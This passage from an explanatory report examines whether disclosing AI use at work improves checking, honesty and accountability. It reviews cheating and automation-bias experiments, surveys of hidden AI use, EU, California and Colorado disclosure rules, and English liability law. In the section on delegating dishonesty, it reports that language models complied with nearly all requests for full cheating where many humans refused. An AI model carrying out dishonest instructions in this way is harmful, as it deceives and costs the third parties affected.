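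But experiments on disclosure disagree. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note evidence that feedback, sanctions and norms can reduce the harmful effects. They caution that the more favourable experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars to study advisers with reputations to protect. They argue that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. The analyst's firm presumably wants the client to come back, so competition may already discourage some carelessness.

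### How much people have to spell out

AI could also weaken people's scruples before they disclose anything. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments on cheating mentioned earlier. In the first, 597 people had to report ten die rolls that only they could see, with more money for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

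- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify what the machine should report for each possible roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they picked example data to train it.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit.

An analyst could be similarly vague by asking a chatbot for "a strong growth figure". That request contains nothing false, even if it makes a false figure more likely.

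The results were less alarming in a further study, in which 390 people wrote instructions for both human and machine agents in ordinary language, as chatbot users do. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and the study found no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The machines were much more likely to comply. Without added safeguards, three of the four language models tested complied with 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating and the fourth with 79 per cent, whereas many human agents refused even though they would have earned more by complying. Newer models may behave differently.

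None of these experiments tested disclosure, but they suggest that its wording could matter. A client who reads "The analyst used AI" can't tell whether the analyst asked for an accurate figure or a flattering one. If the analyst had to attach the instructions, a vague request would protect the analyst less.

### Expecting to answer for the result

The commitment view depends on the assumption that people check more when they expect to justify their work. People who use automated aids could check more. In the first study in Skitka's *Automation*, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that told them when to respond to events. The aid failed to mention 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

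The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always right. They even underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82 per cent when it was really 94 per cent. So a general warning that AI makes mistakes, which is all that many disclosures contain, may do little to make its user check. (The students with the aid still did better overall, because it was usually right.)

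Making people accountable seems to help more. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 2000 that people were less likely to rely too heavily on an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Those whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students held accountable.

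Professionals may respond less to being held accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Perhaps pilots expect to answer for their flying whatever a researcher tells them. An analyst whose name is on a report may feel the same, in which case a line disclosing AI use would add little to their sense of accountability.

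A disclosure also does little to hold people accountable unless somebody acts on it. The students had reason to think that someone would examine their performance. If neither the client nor the manager ever asks how the analyst checked the figures, the analyst may soon treat the disclosure as a formality. And fear of blame can make people agree with a machine instead of checking it, as some auditors and radiologists seem to do.

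### How many people hide their AI use

Surveys give very different answers about hidden AI use:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti, 2025 | Office workers in six countries | 32% of those using AI at work hid it from their employer |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | Employees in 47 countries | 57% had used AI in non-transparent ways |
| Atlassian, 2026 | US knowledge workers | Nearly 80% said they were open with managers and peers |

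EMARKETER's *AI at work* reports the Ivanti figures. The 57 per cent comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 32,000 workers led by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues. The most recent figure is from Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*.

The surveys conflict less than they seem to. Gillespie and colleagues counted people who had ever avoided mentioning AI or presented its output as their own, whereas Atlassian asked about usual habits. Someone who is usually open with their boss about using AI may still have once passed off a chatbot's paragraph as their own, so the differences between the surveys don't show that secrecy has declined since 2025.

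People who hide AI use from colleagues may also hide it from researchers. Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers for *Underreporting of AI use*. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Alex Imas says that about 60 per cent admitted using AI, but the students estimated that almost 90 per cent of their peers used it. KQED points out that the students may have underreported their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both.

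### Why they keep quiet

The Ivanti survey suggests that smaller penalties for disclosing AI use would only partly reduce secrecy, because fear of a penalty is not the only reason people stay silent. Of those who hid their AI use, 27 per cent cited imposter syndrome and not wanting others to question their abilities, and 24 per cent cited negative public perceptions of AI. But 36 per cent said they liked having a "secret advantage", which is a reason to stay silent even if colleagues think highly of AI users.

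Job insecurity may also make people more secretive. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites a ResumeBuilder survey in which 62.8 per cent had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, rising to 74.3 per cent at companies that had already laid people off. The first figure seems to cover only workers who were anxious about layoffs, so it is weak evidence about workers in general.

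*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites research in which students who felt more guilt about using AI were less willing to report it. It also describes a theory that some underreporting is unintentional, because people lose track of how much the AI contributed once they see the finished text.

Some people see nothing to disclose. One of Fang and colleagues' participants wrote that using AI in a certain way "isn't really any different than having a friend to bounce ideas off". Others are unsure what they should disclose. *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (Boles, 2026) describes a project by Sarah Newman of Harvard's metaLAB, who puts out a wooden box for anonymous confessions about AI. One person admitted to using it to write official policy language without necessarily disclosing this, and another to cheating on an ethics training course for AI research. "People don't know what the rules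 are," Newman says. A clear rule could help people who are unsure, but probably not the person who cheated.

Organisations sometimes choose not to disclose AI use as well. According to UVA Darden, Business Insider told its journalists that they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. An analyst at a firm with a similar policy might have to go against the firm's practice to disclose any AI use.

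In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 66 per cent of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. Both figures include people who had rarely done so; 42 per cent had relied on unevaluated output at least sometimes. These results don't show whether people who concealed their AI use checked the output less than those who disclosed it. Atlassian's respondents were mostly open about using AI, even though its experiment found that colleagues think worse of people who mention it. The respondents may not know about this penalty, or they may think honesty is worth it, a motive the simple model leaves out.

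### When an employer can see the AI use

Very few experiments, if any, seem to have made AI disclosure compulsory and then measured checking or errors. The closest is a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026), in which workers couldn't hide their AI use from the person evaluating them.

Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After each choice, they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. A human resources specialist then scored the workers, and some got an offer of more work at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for two-thirds of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

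| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Visibility made people use the AI less without making them better at judging when to use it. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. Almog compared their behaviour with a simulation that randomly overrode 14 per cent of the AI recommendations that workers in the private group had accepted, and accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both.

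The AI was right 85 per cent of the time, so a worker who cared only about accuracy should have switched to its answer whenever they were less than 85 per cent sure of their own. When Almog later asked some of the workers to score each other, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use and added 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy. In Almog's model, a worker who expects that penalty should switch only when less than 49 per cent sure (85 minus 36), which means knowingly giving up some correct answers.

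The fear was hard to remove. Workers used the AI just as little when they knew that the specialist had heard good things about their record. Almog had also planned to mention AI use in the workers' public feedback, but about 30 per cent of those asked wanted it left out. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports a companion experiment in which people relied on the AI less and performed worse, even though the impression they made had no effect on their pay.

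None of the three views predicts this drawback. An analyst who has to disclose might just use the chatbot less, without checking more or hiding anything. Whether that leads to fewer errors depends on how good the chatbot is. The workers' first choices were right only 55 per cent of the time, so ignoring the AI usually hurt them. But an analyst who looks up market figures in a reliable source instead of asking a chatbot that invents them would make fewer errors.

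Almog's workers also had no way to evade the monitoring, whereas most disclosure rules depend on people reporting themselves. Cain warns in a dissertation that people may go out of their way to avoid triggering a required disclosure, even when this is costly. If a firm requires disclosure only for text that AI "generated", analysts could retype a chatbot's draft and call it their own.

In the simple model, a firm with a 5 per cent chance of catching silent users would have to raise their loss when caught from 5 to more than 15 before they did better by disclosing. It could instead leave the loss at 5 and raise the chance of catching them to just over 15 per cent, for example by auditing a sample of chat histories. Logging all AI use would make hiding it harder still, but Almog's results suggest that some analysts would then avoid the AI even when it would help them.

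A firm could test disclosure rules by randomly assigning analysts to have no rule, to disclose any AI use, or to disclose it and list the figures they checked. It would put a few wrong figures in the chatbot's answers, count how many reached the final reports, and compare the analysts' disclosures with the software's records. It would also have to count errors in every report, because the analysts who disclose may be the ones who would have checked anyway.

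## What disclosure rules say about who answers for errors

Legislators, courts, journals and software projects have written disclosure rules without waiting for such a test. Their rules differ in who must tell whom, what they must say, whether a named person must accept responsibility, and what happens if nobody discloses. Under almost all of them, a person or company answers for an error whether or not anyone mentions AI. The rules differ more on whether careful human review makes a label unnecessary.

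### Review instead of a label

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say so if AI generated or altered the text. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The only grace period, which gave makers of older AI systems time to add machine-readable marks to their output, ended on 2 December, so all of Article 50 now applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

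The duty falls on the organisation, not employees who work under its control, so the analyst's firm would have to add any label. But a report for one client probably doesn't need one. Under guidelines the European Commission (2026) issued in July, text counts as published only if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated readers can see it. The guidelines give a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client as an example of text outside the rule. The rule could apply if the firm put the market report on its website.

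Even then, the firm could omit the label only if someone with relevant knowledge had examined the substance of the text, or an editor with the power to reject it had controlled its content. Either process must include checking facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count, and any substantial AI change after the sign-off cancels the exemption.

The other condition is that a person or company holds legal responsibility for the publication. A company is enough, so no individual has to put their name to the text. The guidelines say that the responsible party's identity should be easy to find, but they accept a website's terms and conditions as a place for it. They don't consider an AI label clear enough if it appears only in terms of use that people seldom read. Readers of a reviewed article may therefore have to search the terms and conditions to learn who is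 responsible for it, even though readers of an unreviewed one should see straight away that AI wrote it.

California made a similar trade for medical messages. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health to say so and explain how to reach a human. A letter has to start with the disclaimer, and an online chat has to show it throughout. A message needs neither the disclaimer nor the contact instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" it. The law doesn't define those words, and it doesn't require the clinic to name the reviewer or record the review.

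A patient could therefore receive two AI-drafted messages, only one of which discloses the AI. The clinic can lawfully leave the disclosure off the reviewed message. But if that message contained an error and the patient later learned that AI had drafted it, the patient might react as people in the trust experiments did when someone else exposed the AI use.

### A signature as well as a label

Courts have taken different approaches to disclosing and checking AI use. In 2023 Michael Baylson, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers to disclose any use of AI in a filing and to certify that they had verified every citation. That same year Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate but dropped it in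 2024, and reminded lawyers that using AI would not excuse misconduct.

Chambers and Partners' *Digital explainer* describes a British claim form on which the lawyer must sign a statement that each cited authority exists, that the citation leads to it, and that it supports the point. A lawyer who signs when an authority is false should expect a referral to the regulator, whether a chatbot invented the case or a trainee misremembered it. Lawyers also have less reason to hide their use of AI, since they don't have to declare it. But the form doesn't alert the judge to filings that may need a closer look.

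Scientific journals generally want authors to disclose their use of AI and to remain responsible for their papers. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to describe how they used AI. It says chatbots can't be authors because they can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. *Nature* also bars AI authors, but doesn't require human authors to disclose AI use that was only for copy-editing.

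Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have a similar rule. Each contribution carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a developer certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The project's guidance forbids AI tools from adding that line. The human who submits the code must review it and take full responsibility for it. They should also name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line. The signature originally covered the code's origin and licence, so the guidance expands what it covers.

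Colorado's new law also requires disclosure even when a human approves the technology's recommendation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An organisation must tell people if it uses automated technology that materially influences decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. That person can then ask for a "meaningful human review", which the organisation must provide if commercially reasonable.

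| Rule | Who tells whom | What they must say | Who accepts responsibility | If nobody tells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | Publisher tells readers | AI generated or altered the text, unless exempt | A person or company, if claiming the review exemption | Fine |
| California | Health provider tells patient | AI wrote the message and how to reach a human, unless reviewed | Nobody by name | Action by state regulators or medical boards |
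| Colorado | Organisation tells the person affected | AI's part in the decision | Nobody by name | Action by the attorney general |
| Baylson's order | Lawyer tells the court | AI use, and that citations are verified | The lawyer | Up to the judge |
| British claim form | Lawyer tells the court | Authorities are real and relevant | The lawyer | No duty to mention AI; referral for false authorities |
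| Medical journal editors | Authors tell editors and readers | How they used AI | The authors | Up to the journal |
| Linux kernel | Developer tells maintainers | Which AI tool helped | The developer | Up to the maintainers |

In the EU and California, human review can replace the AI label when the audience is the general public. Journals and the kernel project want both review and a label, perhaps because their audiences can use the information. A maintainer who knows that AI wrote some code can look for the mistakes AI tends to make, but a patient can do little with the knowledge that AI wrote a letter. Colorado doesn't fit this pattern, but its notice is useful because it tells people they can contest the decision.

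### What a hurried reviewer is signing

Rules that rely on review assume that reviewers can catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that this assumption is mostly wrong. People often can't tell when an algorithm is mistaken, and they override it in the wrong cases. Green thinks the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors pass responsibility to the frontline worker who is supposed to be in charge. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that a written policy creates it in advance.

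Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Other researchers accept much of this diagnosis but are less pessimistic about oversight. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that it can work if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a human may be there to correct errors, to slow a process down or simply to be accountable, and argue that lawmakers should decide which they want. Both papers make the demand for oversight more precise, but neither removes Green's worry that an organisation will claim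 to meet the conditions without testing whether it does.

His critique also applies better to predictions about people than to factual reports. He was mainly concerned with algorithms that inform government decisions, such as scores predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody making that decision can look up whether the defendant will reoffend, but the analyst's figure has a source, so a reviewer with enough time can check it. Review is therefore a more reasonable substitute for a label when the work is a factual report.

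The weak point in California's law is review time. If a doctor has 20 minutes to approve 40 AI-drafted messages, or 30 seconds each, nothing in the law's text clearly prevents the clinic from counting this as review and dropping the disclaimer. If one message is wrong, the patient will see it as the doctor's own mistake. This is the worst case for the doctor, because the patient doesn't know that AI drafted the message or that the doctor had only 30 seconds to check it.

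The EU's exemption is harder to abuse. A thirty-second review would probably count as cursory approval, so a publisher that relied on such reviews would have to label the text. The publisher would also pay the fine, which gives it some reason to allow reviewers enough time. But a regulator would first have to find out how long the reviews took, and the guidelines set no minimum review time.

Colorado's definition of meaningful review comes closest to what Sterz and colleagues want. The reviewer must have training, authority to override the decision, and enough information about the system's limits and the main factors behind its output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". But the definition doesn't mention how much time the reviewer gets, and telling people not to defer to a machine may not stop them. The review happens only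 after someone has lost a job or a loan and asked for a review.

Lawyers, authors and kernel developers are less likely to take the blame for errors they had little control over, because they can usually decline to sign until they have checked the work. But a scientist may have to answer for a paragraph that a co-author generated without telling anyone, and an employee may have little choice about when to submit code.

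None of these rules requires an organisation to disclose how much time a reviewer had, so saying only that a person reviewed the work could mislead people in the same way as an unusable manual mode.

### What disclosure does to liability in England

None of the three statutes seems to cover the analyst's private report, so if the client sued, the outcome would depend on contract and negligence law. The fullest guide for England and Wales is a legal statement on AI harms published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by a senior judge. The statement isn't binding, but Mills & Reeve expects it to be highly influential (*FutureProof*, 2026).

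Under the statement, staying silent about AI can make a professional's legal position worse. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that failing to be transparent with a client about where AI has been used "may be a breach of duty". The January draft seems to have been firmer. CMS's *UKJT consultation* summarises it as saying that failing to disclose will often be a breach in itself, but that transparency doesn't excuse poor oversight. The final statement still demands oversight, and Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* quotes its view that a professional who doesn't oversee an AI's output is "likely to be found negligent".

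So the analyst can't escape liability for an unchecked figure by disclosing that they used a chatbot. How much a failure to disclose strengthens a client's negligence claim depends on causation, because the client has to show that the breach caused the loss. If the analyst never checked the figure, the client can rely on that and hardly needs the nondisclosure. If the analyst checked it with reasonable care and still missed the error, the nondisclosure may be the client's best argument. The client would then have to show that knowing about the chatbot would have changed something, such as prompting them to verify the figure themselves.

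Disclosure might also reduce what the firm pays. Under the English rule of contributory negligence, courts can reduce damages when the injured party was partly at fault. Unlike the American rule of that name, it doesn't defeat the whole claim. A&O Shearman gives the example of a commercial user who ignores the warnings supplied with an AI system. The firm could try a similar argument against a client who had read that nobody had checked the figures. A vague statement that the analyst used AI would probably help much less, since the client couldn't tell from it that anything was left to check.

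Disclosure affects liability most clearly when a chatbot deals with the public. A court is likely to treat a chatbot's words as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with the company's authority. It may be less likely to do so if the company clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says that nobody reviews it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, therefore advise organisations to warn users that their chatbots can be wrong and don't express the organisation's views. The protection is limited, because the company may still have implied that it had tested the tool or that the tool was accurate. Google's label did not protect it in the Munich court, which applied German law.

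The EU's rule lets a publisher avoid a label by reviewing the text. This contrasts awkwardly with England, where a company may reduce its liability by adding a label and saying that it reviews nothing. The consulting firm couldn't easily do the same, because its client is paying for an analyst's judgement.

English law can also give a client reason to blame the individual even when the employer pays. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that an employer can be liable for an employee's negligent use of an AI tool, but generally not in the same way for the tool itself. A client who wants the firm's money may therefore try to prove that the analyst was careless, and the judgment would record that carelessness if the client succeeded. The client could instead rely on the contract or on the firm's own failings, such as poor training.

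Patients of the National Health Service (NHS) may also have a claim against the trust that runs their hospital, because the trust has a duty to them that it can't hand over to anyone else. A&O Shearman says a trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. This protects the patient and reduces the need to find a doctor to blame.

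Without such a duty, there may be a responsibility gap. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) notes that a claim against a clinician may fail if the clinician reasonably relied on an AI that was wrong. The patient might then turn to the developer, but England's strict product liability law probably doesn't cover a chatbot. The firm's client could be in the same position if the analyst had used a reputable tool and checked its output properly.

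The statement also says that professionals can be negligent for *not* using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* includes the example of an auditor who has far too many transactions to check by hand and doesn't use AI to look for fraud. In such work, disclosing that no AI was used could eventually be an admission that helps the client's case.

### What Colorado's law divides, and what it leaves alone

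Colorado's law deals with fault more directly, but only for unlawful discrimination in the decisions it covers. Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants, and a rejected applicant wins $100,000 for discrimination. The court must divide the fault between the employer and the software's developer. If it finds the developer 60 per cent at fault, the developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000.

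A contract that made the employer reimburse the developer's $60,000 would generally be void, so a powerful developer can't use its terms of sale to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. But the developer owes nothing under this section if the employer used the software in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also creates no new joint and several liability, so if the developer went bankrupt, the applicant might collect only the employer's $40,000, unless existing law allowed more.

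The law divides fault between developers and deployers, the businesses that use the technology. A recruiter who approved the ranking would presumably count as part of the employer and get no separate share. The law also adds no new way to assign fault to the applicant, which matters because some of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors moved the AI's fault to the victim. People may still blame the recruiter, and the employer may still fire them.

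Disclosure doesn't change these shares. An employer can't defend itself by showing that it gave every required notice or that the software made the recommendation. Failing to give notice is a separate violation, which only the attorney general can pursue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually first give the business 60 days to fix the violation, if it can be fixed.

The notice could still affect who pays. A rejected applicant who receives one can ask for the names of the software and its developer. Without the notice, the applicant may never learn that there was a second company to sue.
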